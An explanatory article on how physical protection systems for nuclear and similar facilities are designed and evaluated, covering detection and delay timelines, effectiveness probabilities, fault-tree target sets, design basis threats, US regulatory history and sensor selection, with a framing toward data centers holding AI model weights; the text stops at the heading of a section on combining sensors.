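# Physical protection systems: how facility security is designed, calculated and tested, and what this means for data centers holding frontier AI models

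## What a physical protection system does and how its performance is measured

A physical protection system (PPS) is the combination of sensors, barriers, people and procedures that prevents theft or sabotage at a fixed site. Nuclear facilities have the most developed ones. Most of the method for designing and evaluating them comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now recommends a very similar one to its member states. Little of the method is specific to nuclear material, so it suits any site where losing a single asset would do serious harm, including a data center that holds the weights of a frontier AI model. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

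A physical protection system has three functions: detection (noticing and confirming an intrusion), delay (slowing the intruder) and response (sending people to stop the intruder). None is worth much alone. Mary Lynn Garcia, a former Sandia staff member who wrote the field's best-known textbook, gave cameras as an example in an interview with Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*. She said they are mostly valuable for the footage they provide afterwards. That footage helps to catch a thief, but it comes too late for an asset the owner must not lose.

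### Detection, delay and response on one timeline

Suppose an intruder wants to wreck a machine in a locked room. The site and numbers in this example are invented. Three of the obstacles on the way have sensors, and each sensor triggers when the intruder starts to breach that obstacle. An operator takes 30 seconds to confirm the alarm, and the responders take another 240 seconds to reach the machine, so they arrive 270 seconds after the alarm.

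| Intruder's task | Seconds it takes | Seconds left when it begins | If the first alarm comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence (sensor) | 30 | 450 | Responders arrive with 180 seconds to spare |
| Cross the yard | 60 | 420 | No sensor |
| Force the outer door (sensor) | 90 | 360 | Responders arrive with 90 seconds to spare |
| Walk down the corridor | 30 | 270 | No sensor |
| Force the inner door (sensor) | 180 | 240 | Responders arrive 30 seconds too late |
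| Wreck the machine | 60 | 60 | No sensor |

Response time starts at the alarm, regardless of what the intruder has already done. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point (CDP) of this path, the last place where detection still leaves responders enough time to arrive.

So only delay after detection counts. Suppose the owner adds a second fence outside the first, with no sensor on it, and an intruder needs five minutes to get through. The responders gain nothing, because nobody knows the intruder is there. If the owner adds those five minutes of delay at the inner door instead, an alarm there leaves 540 seconds, which is plenty. The rule appears in the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021). It fits the advice in Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of teaching slides, to put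 detection toward the perimeter and delay near the target.

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) draws the timeline three more times to show how late detection, too little delay from barriers, or a slow response can let an intruder finish before responders can step in. An owner can partly make up for weakness in one of these areas by strengthening another. Garcia gave Purvis the example of a small business whose police are 20 minutes away. The business needs more than 20 minutes of delay. If it can't build that, it can stop leaving money in the till overnight.

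### The measures, from P_D to P_E

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (Nuclear Security Series No. 49-T, July 2025) contains the current international definitions.

The probability of detection (P_D) is the chance that a sensor picks up an intrusion and that someone then correctly assesses the alarm as real. *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a Sandia National Laboratories training course, states, "Detection without assessment is not detection." P_D is the product of the two chances, so if a fence sensor trips on 80 percent of climbs and the operator correctly assesses 75 percent of the resulting alarms, P_D = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Even an excellent sensor can have a low P_D, for example if foxes set it off every night and the operator stops checking its alarms.

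Delay time is the time an adversary needs to get through a barrier or cover a distance. In the example, the inner door delays an adversary with particular tools by 180 seconds. For theft, delay on the way out also counts, because the thief has to leave with the goods. Response time is measured here from the first alarm until enough responders are in the right place, which takes 270 seconds in the example.

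The probability of interruption (P_I) is the chance that responders reach the adversary before the theft or sabotage is complete. When the times are fixed, as they are here, P_I is simply the chance of at least one detection at or before the critical detection point. Give the outer door a P_D of 0.5. The intruder gets past the fence undetected with probability 0.4 and past the outer door with probability 0.5, so past both with probability 0.2, and P_I is 0.8. The sensor on the inner door does not enter into it, even if its P_D is 0.99. (Real times vary from one attempt to the next, which Sandia's EASI method allows for.)

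The probability of neutralization (P_N) is the chance that responders who arrive in time stop the adversary or make the adversary give up. If they win 18 of 20 simulated engagements, a rough estimate of P_N is 0.9. P_N is probably the least reliable number of the set. Aragon calls neutralization very difficult to measure. According to the speaker's notes for 2010 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the guards are private civilians who have never been attacked, and their effectiveness under fire is unknown.

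System effectiveness (P_E) is the chance that the system defeats a given attack:

P_E = P_I × P_N = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The two factors can be multiplied because P_N is a conditional probability, which assumes that the responders arrived in time. Since P_E is their product, neither factor can make up for a low value of the other. At this site, P_E could not exceed 0.8 even with the best possible responders.

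An adversary can enter a site by many paths, each with its own P_I. The IAEA uses the lowest value, that of the most vulnerable path, as the P_I of the whole design. This is strict but reasonable, because an adversary could choose that path.

### Why deterrence earns no credit

A site that looks strong also deters people from attacking it, but P_E does not measure this effect. The method has left out deterrence from the start. *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (Sandia Laboratories, 1978) listed deterrence alongside detection, delay and response, then set it aside.

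One reason is that deterrence is hard to measure. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories from 2010 call it impossible to measure, while the IAEA handbook calls it "difficult". The handbook adds that the absence of attacks does not prove that the system deterred any, since there may have been nobody to deter.

The other reason is that P_E is the chance of defeating an attack already under way, by which point deterrence has failed.

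Garcia told Purvis in an interview that when an adversary sees a guard and attacks a place down the street instead, this doesn't show whether the first system works. Deterrence may still be worth paying for. The IAEA handbook suggests good lighting, visible guards and random patrols partly to deter attackers. An analyst calculating risk could try to reflect deterrence in the likelihood of attack, but it doesn't belong in P_E.

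### Three design principles

Sandia teaches three principles in addition to the arithmetic. They also appear as system characteristics in the *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), which Sandia prepared for companies applying to build US reactors.

Protection in depth means that the adversary has to defeat or avoid several measures in sequence. This makes the adversary less certain about the system, requires more preparation and adds steps at which the attempt may fail. A more precise test, from the IAEA handbook, is to count the layers that allow detection in time. The invented site passes because it has two, the fence and the outer door. If the responders were farther away and had to travel for 360 seconds instead of 240, the system would need 390 seconds. An alarm at the outer door leaves only 360, so the fence would be the only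 timely layer. P_I would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and the site would lose its protection in depth even though its fences, doors and sensors had not changed.

Balanced protection means comparable protection along every path. The 2008 course from Sandia National Laboratories uses a window in a concrete wall as the standard counterexample. If the invented site (with its original responders) has a side gate that takes as long to climb as the fence but has no sensor, the outer door offers the only timely detection on that path. P_I is then 0.5 for that path and therefore for the site. Better sensors on the fence would be wasted money until somebody secures the gate.

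Minimum consequence of component failure means that the system keeps working when one part fails. Electronics wear out and people skip procedures, so designers provide complementary sensors, a second alarm station, backup power, spare parts and temporary measures such as posting a guard in place of a broken sensor. This problem is easy to miss in a single calculation of P_E, because the 0.72 above holds only when everything works.

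### Prescriptive rules and performance requirements

A regulator can set prescriptive rules or performance requirements. Prescriptive rules specify the security measures, such as the height of a fence, the thickness of a wall or the qualifications of guards. An inspector can check these by measuring the barriers and reading the guards' certificates. Performance requirements start from a design basis threat (DBT), the official description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat, and the operator has to show that its system would stop that adversary.

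If the responders move farther away, P_I drops by a quarter, but the site still passes its inspection because the fence is still the required height. The 2008 course from Sandia National Laboratories makes a similar comparison with a facility that must have two barriers, a means of detection, surveillance, access controls and a response. It then lists four attacks, from one person with no equipment to two people with pistols and a ladder. The facility gets the same result on a checklist of features whichever attack it faces.

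Prescriptive rules are, however, cheap to check and leave little room for argument, whereas performance evaluation requires planning, money, data and regulators competent to review the analysis. The IAEA considers the prescriptive approach effective for establishing compliance but limited for showing how well the security works. Its guidance typically reserves performance-based or combined evaluation for targets whose loss would have graver consequences. In a combined evaluation, the checklist comes first, and the operator corrects any problems it reveals before anyone runs expensive tests.

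The two kinds of requirement overlap. One of the IAEA handbook's examples of a prescriptive requirement is a perimeter sensor with at least a defined probability of sensing a person who crawls, walks or runs. That probability measures the performance of one component, but it doesn't show whether anyone would arrive in time.

### From Sandia's models to the IAEA framework

Serious concern about the physical protection of nuclear facilities began around 1972, according to *Physical Protection* (Myre and de Montmollin). Sandia had already been protecting weapons for many years by then, and its first perimeter detection system dates from 1949 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024).

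By 1974 Sandia was building computer models of attacks on nuclear sites, mainly with money from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) reports that each run of the early models simulated one group of adversaries on one path. Some critics objected that a result for one scenario implies little about the whole site, and others that the tactics were too crude. In response, Sandia's modelers wrote more detailed combat simulations and a faster program that searched a digitized floor plan for critical paths. For each path, the program used EASI to estimate the chance of interruption and another model to estimate the chance of neutralization, then multiplied the two. The IAEA's handbook, published four decades later, uses the same product to calculate P_E.

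The method became known as the Design and Evaluation Process Outline (DEPO). Garcia's textbook, *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001), brought it to a wider audience and divided the subject into three parts: determining the objectives, designing the system and evaluating it. A book review from ASIS International, *Vulnerability Assessment of Physical Protection Systems* (2006), reported that many considered the textbook the standard reference, and a second edition followed in 2007. Sandia National Laboratories scheduled a five-day course on the method, *DEPO*, as recently as October 2025.

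The first step in DEPO is to set objectives. The designer determines what to protect and against whom by describing the facility and its operations, defining the threat, and identifying the targets. The designer then designs a system that uses sensors, alarm assessment, alarm communication and entry control for detection, barriers for delay, and a response force. The next step is to analyze how these parts perform together, using adversary sequence diagrams (layered charts of a site's areas and barriers), path models such as EASI, and a risk analysis. If the result falls short, the designer changes the system and analyzes it again.

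The evaluation framework in the IAEA guidance of 2025 covers similar ground from the side of someone who has to judge a system, often one that already exists. It has four steps:

1. Plan the evaluation, including its purpose and who takes part.
2. Collect the relevant information: regulatory requirements, the facility, its targets and the threat.
3. Conduct the evaluation. Evaluators build a data library of test results, analyze paths, analyze particular attack scenarios and run performance tests, up to force-on-force exercises with a mock adversary team.
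4. Assess overall security by comparing the results with the requirements, and report.

The evaluation ends if the system meets the requirements. Otherwise, the operator identifies modifications and the evaluators repeat the evaluation. Compared with DEPO, the framework gives more weight to the regulator, whose requirements determine whether the system passes, and to the data library, which documents the sources of the detection probabilities and delay times.

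The IAEA's 2021 handbook draws on a training course that Sandia prepared and delivers, so its agreement with Sandia is weaker evidence for the method than independent agreement would be. *The History Of Guns, Gates, And Guards In Nuclear Security* (Sandoval, Williams and Rosano, 2020) argues that the framework is as useful now as it was nearly fifty years ago, but that paper also comes from Sandia and from the commission that paid for the early models.

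## Deciding what to protect and against whom

DEPO and the IAEA framework both begin with the site, its targets and its likely attackers, before anyone chooses a sensor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015), a set of teaching slides, illustrates why with the example of a security officer deciding whether to lock an external door on the 28th floor of a high-rise. Experts may disagree, and the company's rule may cover only external doors below the 20th floor. Sandia instead asks what in the building needs protection, from whom and how well, and whether there are non-security reasons to lock the door or leave it open.

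### Describing the facility

Whitehead and colleagues start with the site boundary, buildings, interior floor plans and points of entry. They then add the facility's operations and the different conditions it will go through. Designers can find much of this in blueprints, process descriptions, safety analysis reports and environmental impact statements. A broader checklist from Sandia National Laboratories includes terrain, weather extremes, working hours, the number of employees, legal liability if guards overreact, and management's view of security.

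Such details affect how well the system works. A motion sensor in a corridor may be excellent at night but useless by day, when staff walk past it every minute. During a maintenance shutdown, contractors fill the site and crews may have dismantled some of the safety equipment. A designer therefore needs a description of each operating state, and probably also needs to walk around the site, because drawings go out of date. During the walk, the designer can also record which sensors work, which doors people prop open, and where the guards actually stand.

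Safety rules can conflict with security. A fire exit has to open easily from the inside, which makes it a poor barrier against a thief on the way out. Whitehead and colleagues expect compromises among safety, operations and security, and these are easier to make before construction starts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, wants applicants to consider safety and security together from the start. In a proposed rule published in June, the NRC (2026) acknowledges that the builders of existing reactors did not account for security in the initial design.

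### Theft targets and sabotage targets

Nobody can protect everything on a site, so the designer looks for the smallest set of targets that is still complete. The designer has to search for theft targets and sabotage targets in different ways.

For theft, the target is the asset itself. The designer lists every place where it is kept or passes through, including temporary ones such as a loading dock, and records how much of it is there and how easily someone could carry it. Sabotage is often aimed at the equipment that keeps the asset safe. Reactor fuel, for example, becomes dangerous when cooling stops, so the pumps that cool it are also targets, and they may be in another building.

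Theft and sabotage also differ in that a thief has to get in and out again, while a saboteur may only have to get in. For this reason, Whitehead and colleagues treat sabotage as harder to protect against at a commercial power plant. When it last revised its threat rule, the NRC (2007) explained that it generally applies its sabotage threat to power reactors and the most sensitive fuel facilities, and its theft threat only to those fuel facilities.

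The distinction also appears in the layout of a site. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design and Security Areas* (2025), a set of training slides for research reactors, describes a site with an outer limited access area and a protected area inside it. The protected area contains vital areas, which hold the equipment that protects against sabotage, and strong rooms, which hold unirradiated fuel that someone might steal.

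Sandia's 2015 slides, which apply the method to an electricity grid, recommend ranking targets by their effect on the system and considering repair and replacement times. An expensive or important-looking asset may have little effect on the grid as a whole, and a key node may lie outside the site.

### Finding vital areas with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unacceptable event and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. For example, a hypothetical plant that must never lose its cooling has two pumps, A and B, either of which can cool it alone. Both run on the same power supply, E, which has no backup.

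Cooling stops if the power supply fails, or if both pumps fail. With "+" for "or" and multiplication for "and", the tree reduces to:

Loss of cooling = E + (A × B)

The two minimal cut sets, or combinations from which no failure can be left out, are {E} and {A, B}. The analyst next replaces each piece of equipment with the room it stands in, because guards and doors protect places. If each piece has its own room, the analyst then has to choose the fewest rooms that include at least one from each cut set.

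| Rooms protected | Can a saboteur still cut the power? | Can a saboteur still wreck both pumps? | Is cooling safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power room | No | Yes | No |
| Pump room A and pump room B | Yes | No | No |
| Power room and pump room A | No | No | Yes |
| Power room and pump room B | No | No | Yes |
| All three | No | No | Yes, at the cost of an extra room |

The algebra gives the same answer. Write E′, A′ and B′ for "the power supply survives", "pump A survives" and "pump B survives", and exchange "and" with "or":

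Cooling survives = E′ × (A′ + B′) = (E′ × A′) + (E′ × B′)

Protecting all the rooms in any one term on the right is enough, so the owner can choose between the terms on cost. If pump room B has three doors and pump room A has one, the vital areas will be the power room and pump room A. A saboteur might still destroy pump B, which would be expensive, but the plant would keep its cooling.

The result depends on the accuracy of the tree, and small changes in the plant can invalidate it. If both pumps are in one room, that room becomes a cut set by itself, and the second pump adds no protection against a saboteur who gets in. The same happens if the control cables for both pumps run through one unguarded corridor. A vehicle bomb could have a similar effect by wrecking two adjoining rooms at once. While pump A is out for repair, only pump B remains, so the owner has to guard pump room B.

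For nuclear power plants, Whitehead and colleagues start from the fault trees that engineers have already drawn up to study accidents. This saves a lot of work, but the trees need some changes first. Accident analysts can leave out combinations of failures that are very unlikely to happen by chance, but a saboteur can cause them on purpose. Analysts may also leave out pipes and walls that hardly ever fail by themselves.

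In US practice, such a combination is called a target set. It can include operator actions as well as equipment, since stopping an operator from opening a valve may do as much harm as breaking the valve. A protection set is a group of locations or systems, such as the power room and pump room A, whose protection prevents the unacceptable event. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that designers of new plants put one such group of equipment in a single hardened structure with one entrance. The NRC has asked the public whether to revise or drop the term "vital area" for power reactors, because their owners now organize protection around target sets, which may include equipment outside the vital areas.

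### Describing the adversary

An adversary may be an outsider, an insider (someone with authorized access who commits or helps with a malicious act), or outsiders working with an insider. For each type, Whitehead and colleagues consider force, stealth, and deceit, such as using a false identity. Attackers can combine these tactics or switch between them.

A useful description has to be specific enough to affect the design. The entries below are invented.

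| Attribute | Entry | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Four people who can split into two pairs | How many responders the site needs, and how many places they must defend at once |
| Motivation | Political; willing to go to prison but not to die | Whether the attackers give up when responders appear |
| Knowledge | Floor plans and shift times | Whether they can find the most vulnerable path |
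| Equipment | Power tools that one person can carry | How long each barrier delays them |
| Tactics | Stealth until an alarm sounds, then force | Which sensors and barriers matter at each stage |
| Inside help | One employee who passes on information | Which procedures the site can no longer treat as secret |

Insiders are the hardest adversaries to describe. A passive insider only provides information, an active one might open a door or disable an alarm, and a violent one might join the attack. Insiders may already be past most of the barriers, so analysts need other methods besides timing a path from the fence. The sample threat in Sandia's 2015 slides has eight attackers in multiple teams, with one or two insiders colluding. The slides describe the insiders as non-violent, then add "active/violent" with three question marks. A designer would need to decide whether insiders could be violent,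 because a guard who might join the attackers changes the estimate of who would win.

### From threat assessment to design basis threat

A site's operator rarely has enough intelligence information to work out which groups might attack it, so this is a job for the state. The IAEA's guidance on national threats begins with a threat assessment, in which intelligence services, police and other agencies pool what they know about the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries. Officials exclude those with no plausible interest in nuclear sites or no means of attacking one. They combine the rest into a representative adversary, which need not resemble any actual group. Its size may be based on one group's past attacks and its tools on another's.

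The state then decides how much of this threat each operator must be able to defeat. Sandia's 2015 slides rank adversaries from protesters to nation states and divide that range into threats the site is responsible for, threats the state is responsible for, and accepted risk. The design basis threat marks the limit of what the site must handle. Under the US regulation 10 CFR 50.13, a reactor owner does not have to design against attack by a foreign government, whereas the proposed Security Level 5 for AI developers is meant to defend against the most capable states.

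For facilities where an attack would do less harm, a state may instead write a representative threat statement. This is usually simpler, and the regulator can use it to set prescriptive rules. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides, either document can serve as a basis for design.

IAEA guidance does not bind states, and the agency does not define a common threat for all of them. Its 2025 guidance on evaluation, for instance, does not explicitly cover measures against aircraft or attacks from a distance, but the IAEA notes that states can apply its general methods to such measures if their national threat statements call for it.

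In the United States, the NRC defines the threat that operators must defend against and checks that they can do so. Its staff follow intelligence reports and stay in touch with intelligence and law enforcement agencies (NRC, 2025). The NRC's *Executive Summary for "Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles"* outlines a five-step process for new adversary tactics, starting with routine screening of intelligence and then a closer assessment. Operators then write site-specific plans for security, training and contingencies based on the threat the NRC has defined.

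### What the US rule makes public

The general part of the description of the US threat is public. It is in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, which is available in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The text in force in July 2026 describes one threat for sabotage and another for theft, in almost identical wording.

Both threats include a determined violent assault, an attack by stealth, and deception. The attackers may come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, or as individuals through separate ones. They have military training and skills, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They may use land or water vehicles and may have help from an active or passive insider. Both threats also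 include an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

The rule does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs, and it does not list aircraft or drones among the threats. The NRC keeps more specific information in non-public documents. Some are classified, and others are Safeguards Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. The detailed method for developing target sets is also Safeguards Information, according to Whitehead and colleagues.

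This secrecy makes sense because an attacker who knew how many people a site had planned for could bring more. But it also means that most outsiders can't check whether the number is sensible. They can see that the NRC assumes trained attackers, but not how many.

### The case for and against a fixed threat

Defenders of the design basis threat argue that nobody can judge a design without one. In the timeline example, the invented site had a P_I of 0.8, assuming that the inner door would delay the intruder by 180 seconds. With better tools, the intruder might get through in 60. An alarm at the outer door would then leave responders 240 seconds, but they need 270. Only detection at the fence would still be timely, and P_I would fall to 0.6. Neither number can be used to judge the design until someone decides which tools the intruder has. A fixed threat also lets a regulator hold two operators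 to the same standard and lets an operator know when the work is done.

The same arithmetic supports one of the main criticisms, which is that a design that passes against the official adversary may do much worse against a slightly stronger one, and the official result does not show this. Of two sites that meet the same requirement, one might lose a few points of P_E when a fifth attacker joins four, while the other's P_E collapses because its responders can defend only one building at a time. Attackers who learn or guess the official adversary's strength have a reason to slightly exceed it.

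This weakness lies more in how people use a defined threat than in having one. Evaluators can set the pass mark against one adversary, then repeat the calculation with more attackers, better tools or a more active insider to see how quickly the result deteriorates. Whitehead and colleagues include planning for future changes in the threat among their best practices. But protection beyond the pass mark costs money, and an operator that has already passed has little reason to pay for it.

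Critics also object that regulators negotiate the design basis threat around what operators can afford and are slow to update it. The history of the US version provides some evidence for both complaints.

### The US threat since September 2001

Design basis threats have been in the NRC's regulations since 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency first strengthened them through orders dated April 29, 2003. It proposed a new public rule in November 2005 and published the final version in March 2007, almost four years after the orders gave plants a new threat to plan for. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, the final rule made requirements similar to those in the orders generally applicable, with adjustments for what the agency had learned in the meantime.

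The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the changes in 2006. It found that the NRC had used a generally logical and well-defined process and that the new threat was larger, with more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. But the NRC's staff had revised some of their recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which objected to certain weapons, among other things. NRC officials attributed the revisions to further analysis of intelligence. The auditors concluded that the process made it look as if the staff had considered what the industry thought feasible to defend against, though they did not establish that industry pressure had caused the revisions.

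It may be reasonable to consider feasibility, because a private guard force cannot be ready for every possible attack and a state has to draw the line somewhere. But this is a decision about who is responsible, which is different from an estimate of what attackers can do. If officials remove a weapon from the threat an operator must defend against because the defense is too expensive, the weapon still exists, and either another agency has to deal with it or somebody has to accept the risk. When officials make the estimate and assign responsibility together in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has taken responsibility for the threats the operator doesn't cover.

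Industry is again involved in discussions of the design basis threat. In October 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, sent the NRC a non-public letter recommending revisions to it. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists participants from the NRC, the institute, reactor operators and their partners, and a security simulation company at a meeting to clarify the letter. The NRC's (2026) notice of a June meeting also includes federal and state agencies, and another closed meeting with industry followed on July 15, according to the NRC's *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026). Operators have to take part at some point because they know their sites and will have to carry out whatever is decided. The public cannot check whether the NRC has weakened the threat, and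 the meetings do not show that it has.

Aircraft and drones are better tests of how the NRC handles new dangers. After September 2001 it considered requiring plants to defend against aircraft. It decided not to, this time because it considered that the job of other named bodies, the Transportation Security Administration and other federal agencies.

The NRC argued mainly that the danger from drones was small. It had Sandia study them as sightings near nuclear plants became more frequent. In October 2019, after a two-year review, the NRC announced that it would not require plants to defend against drones (NucNet, 2019). The assessment is classified, but the NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020) gives two conclusions. Plants had no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" that attackers could exploit with commercially available drones to cause sabotage or theft, and security planning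 already accounted for anything a drone might see from above, because the official adversary is assumed to have inside information.

The point about surveillance is fairly persuasive, since an insider could probably reveal more than an overhead camera. The other conclusion depends on what drones could do when Sandia studied them, and commercial drones have become considerably more capable since 2019. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, objected at the time in *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*. It argued that rapid advances had given terrorists new ways to defeat plant security, and called on Congress to demand updated security plans. The NRC's staff continue to monitor threats, but as of July 2026 the public text of 10 CFR 73.1 did not mention drones as a threat.

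A less familiar example is nuclear material of moderate strategic significance (Category II), whose security requirements date from 1979. Studies after September 2001 found vulnerabilities that the rules did not address, and the NRC ordered extra measures at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material. Because only small non-power reactors held Category II material at the time, the NRC relied on measures at those sites and developed none specific to the category. New reactor designs that use more highly enriched fuel have made this gap important, and in June 2026 the NRC proposed to close it.

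### The 2026 proposal

That change is part of a much larger revision. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said when announcing the proposal that the agency's security regulations had for too long reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The NRC in effect agrees with its critics that the rules are outdated, but it disagrees with many of them about how to fix them.

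Reactor owners currently have to protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent releases of radioactive material that would cause doses above certain limits. The NRC argues that this would suit reactors without a conventional core, and that existing plants would comply by continuing to do what they do now. Those plants could also choose to adopt the new approach.

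It would also tie target identification more closely to the design basis threat. Owners who adopt the new objective would look for "achievable" target sets. A set is achievable if the official adversary could destroy or disable it, its loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the limits, and the plant could not correct the damage in time after the attack. In the invented cooling plant, if walls alone would keep the official adversary away from the power supply and one of the pumps, neither combination would be achievable.

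An owner who could show this for a whole reactor, without relying on guards, alarms or operators, would be exempt from most of the NRC's main physical protection rule for reactors, though cybersecurity and some other requirements would still apply. This is a sensible reward for building a plant that is hard to sabotage, but it makes the choice of official adversary more important. Choosing one that is too weak already risks leaving a plant with too little security, and under the proposal it could also help exempt the plant from having a guard force at all.

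In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman called saving money for reactor owners the "clear objective" of the rule. He objected that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would cause radioactive releases worse than those from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The group welcomed the stronger protection for more highly enriched fuel. The NRC estimates that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. That total includes changes to drug testing and other programs, so it doesn't show how much would come from physical protection.

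The comment period for the proposed security rule ended on July 27, 2026. In late October, the NRC finalized a different rule, on evidence for reactor license applications. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order, so the security rule was presumably still a proposal then.

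## Choosing sensors, barriers and responders

A designer who knows the targets and the adversary can start choosing equipment and people. How much each choice matters depends on whether the adversary uses force, stealth or deceit. Sensors matter most against stealth, and entry control against deceit. An attack by force is easy to notice, so its outcome depends mainly on barriers and responders.

### What sensors respond to

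A passive sensor detects energy an intruder gives off, such as body heat or the vibration of footsteps, or a change the intruder causes in a natural field. An active sensor emits energy, such as a microwave beam, and detects changes in the signal that reaches its receiver. According to the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, passive sensors typically produce fewer alarms from harmless causes than active ones in the same surroundings, because the environment can disturb both the signal an active sensor sends and the one it receives.

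Sensors also differ in what they cover. A point sensor protects one door or object, a line sensor triggers when someone crosses a line, and a volumetric sensor covers a space whose edges are hard for an intruder to identify. Hidden sensors are harder for an intruder to find, but visible ones are simpler to install and maintain, and they may deter some people.

| Sensor | Usual place | What it responds to | Common causes of harmless alarms |
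|---|---|---|---|
| Fence vibration sensor | Perimeter fence | Shaking from climbing or cutting | Wind, hail, nearby traffic |
| Seismic sensor | Underground, outdoors | Vibration from footsteps | Wind in trees and poles, heavy vehicles |
| Ported coaxial cable | Underground, outdoors | A disturbance in the electromagnetic field around the cable | Moving water or metal |
| Microwave sensor | Perimeter or room | A change in a transmitted or reflected beam | Vegetation, surface water |
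| Passive infrared sensor | Room, corridor or perimeter | A difference between body heat and the background | Animals, radiators, surfaces warmed by the sun |
| Video motion sensor | Indoors or outdoors | A change in the picture | Clouds, headlights, birds |
| Magnetic switch | Door or window | A magnet moving away as the door opens | Staff using the door |
| Break-wire sensor | Wall, ceiling or vent | A break in an electrical circuit | Very few, but someone has to repair it after each alarm |

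The choice of outdoor sensors depends largely on the surroundings. A perimeter usually has a clear zone, a strip beside the fence with no vegetation or structures, so that the sensors work under similar conditions along its whole length. Interior sensors are easier to choose because conditions inside buildings are more predictable. Some owners also consider radar or thermal cameras that cover the area beyond the boundary. These may give responders extra seconds or minutes, but the IAEA warns that they usually perform worse than sensors at the fence and that wildlife can trigger them often.

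### What a detection probability describes

A sensor's probability of detection (P_D) depends on the installation, the sensitivity setting, the weather, the age of the equipment and the intruder's abilities. The IAEA therefore rejects the practice of quoting a single P_D for a sensor, as manufacturers may do. A claimed P_D of 0.9 is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions, for example that the sensor and operator together detect 90 percent of attempts by one person to climb a particular fence without a ladder, in light wind, at the sensitivity the site uses. The same sensor could have a P_D of 0.5 in a storm or against someone with better equipment.

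A test program has to cover these differences. *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) includes tests under ideal and degraded conditions and tests for vulnerabilities and nuisance alarms, and its examples use test subjects of different sizes who walk or crawl. The number of trials limits how much anyone can conclude from the tests. The IAEA recommends setting up a trial area on the site before choosing a complete system, and testing in every season. A buried sensor, for example, may lose sensitivity when the ground freezes.

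### Nuisance alarms and sensitivity

A nuisance alarm has a harmless cause, such as a deer or an employee who opens the wrong door. If the equipment causes the alarm, for example because a component has failed, the IAEA calls it a false alarm. Both take up the operator's time.

Suppose the owner of the invented site can raise or lower the sensitivity of the fence sensor. At its present medium setting, the sensor has a P_D of 0.6 and produces 40 harmless alarms a day.

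| Sensitivity | Chance of sensing a climb | Harmless alarms per day | Chance of correct assessment | P_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Low | 0.60 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The most sensitive setting gives the worst result, because the operator can't keep up with the alarms. Even at the medium setting, the operator will see about 146,000 harmless alarms in ten years. If someone really tries to climb the fence once in that time, at most one alarm will be real. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time but would miss the real attempt.

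The best remedy is to remove the causes of nuisance alarms. If the owner cuts back the vegetation and tightens the fence, the high setting might produce only 40 alarms a day. The operator's accuracy would then return to 0.75, and P_D would rise to 0.71. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of workshop slides from Sandia National Laboratories, treats P_D as a function of the probability that the sensor alarms, the time needed for communication and assessment, the probability of correct assessment, and the nuisance alarm rate.

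Owners often find it easier to turn the sensitivity down or to mask a troublesome zone so that its alarms no longer reach the operator. Masking makes sense while authorized staff are working there, but somebody has to remember to end it. Alarm logs can reveal these problems. One zone may produce half the alarms on every windy night, or an operator may acknowledge each alarm within a second, too quickly to have looked at the video. A zone that suddenly goes quiet deserves as much attention as a noisy one, especially if the maintenance records show that a technician adjusted it the day before.

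The IAEA recommends using alarm records to plan maintenance and to check that staff carried out tests and temporary measures on time. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016) tells assessors to test a system if its maintenance history raises concerns. At the department's Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, frequent nuisance alarms and a broken camera contributed to the 2012 intrusion by three protesters.

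### Combining sensors

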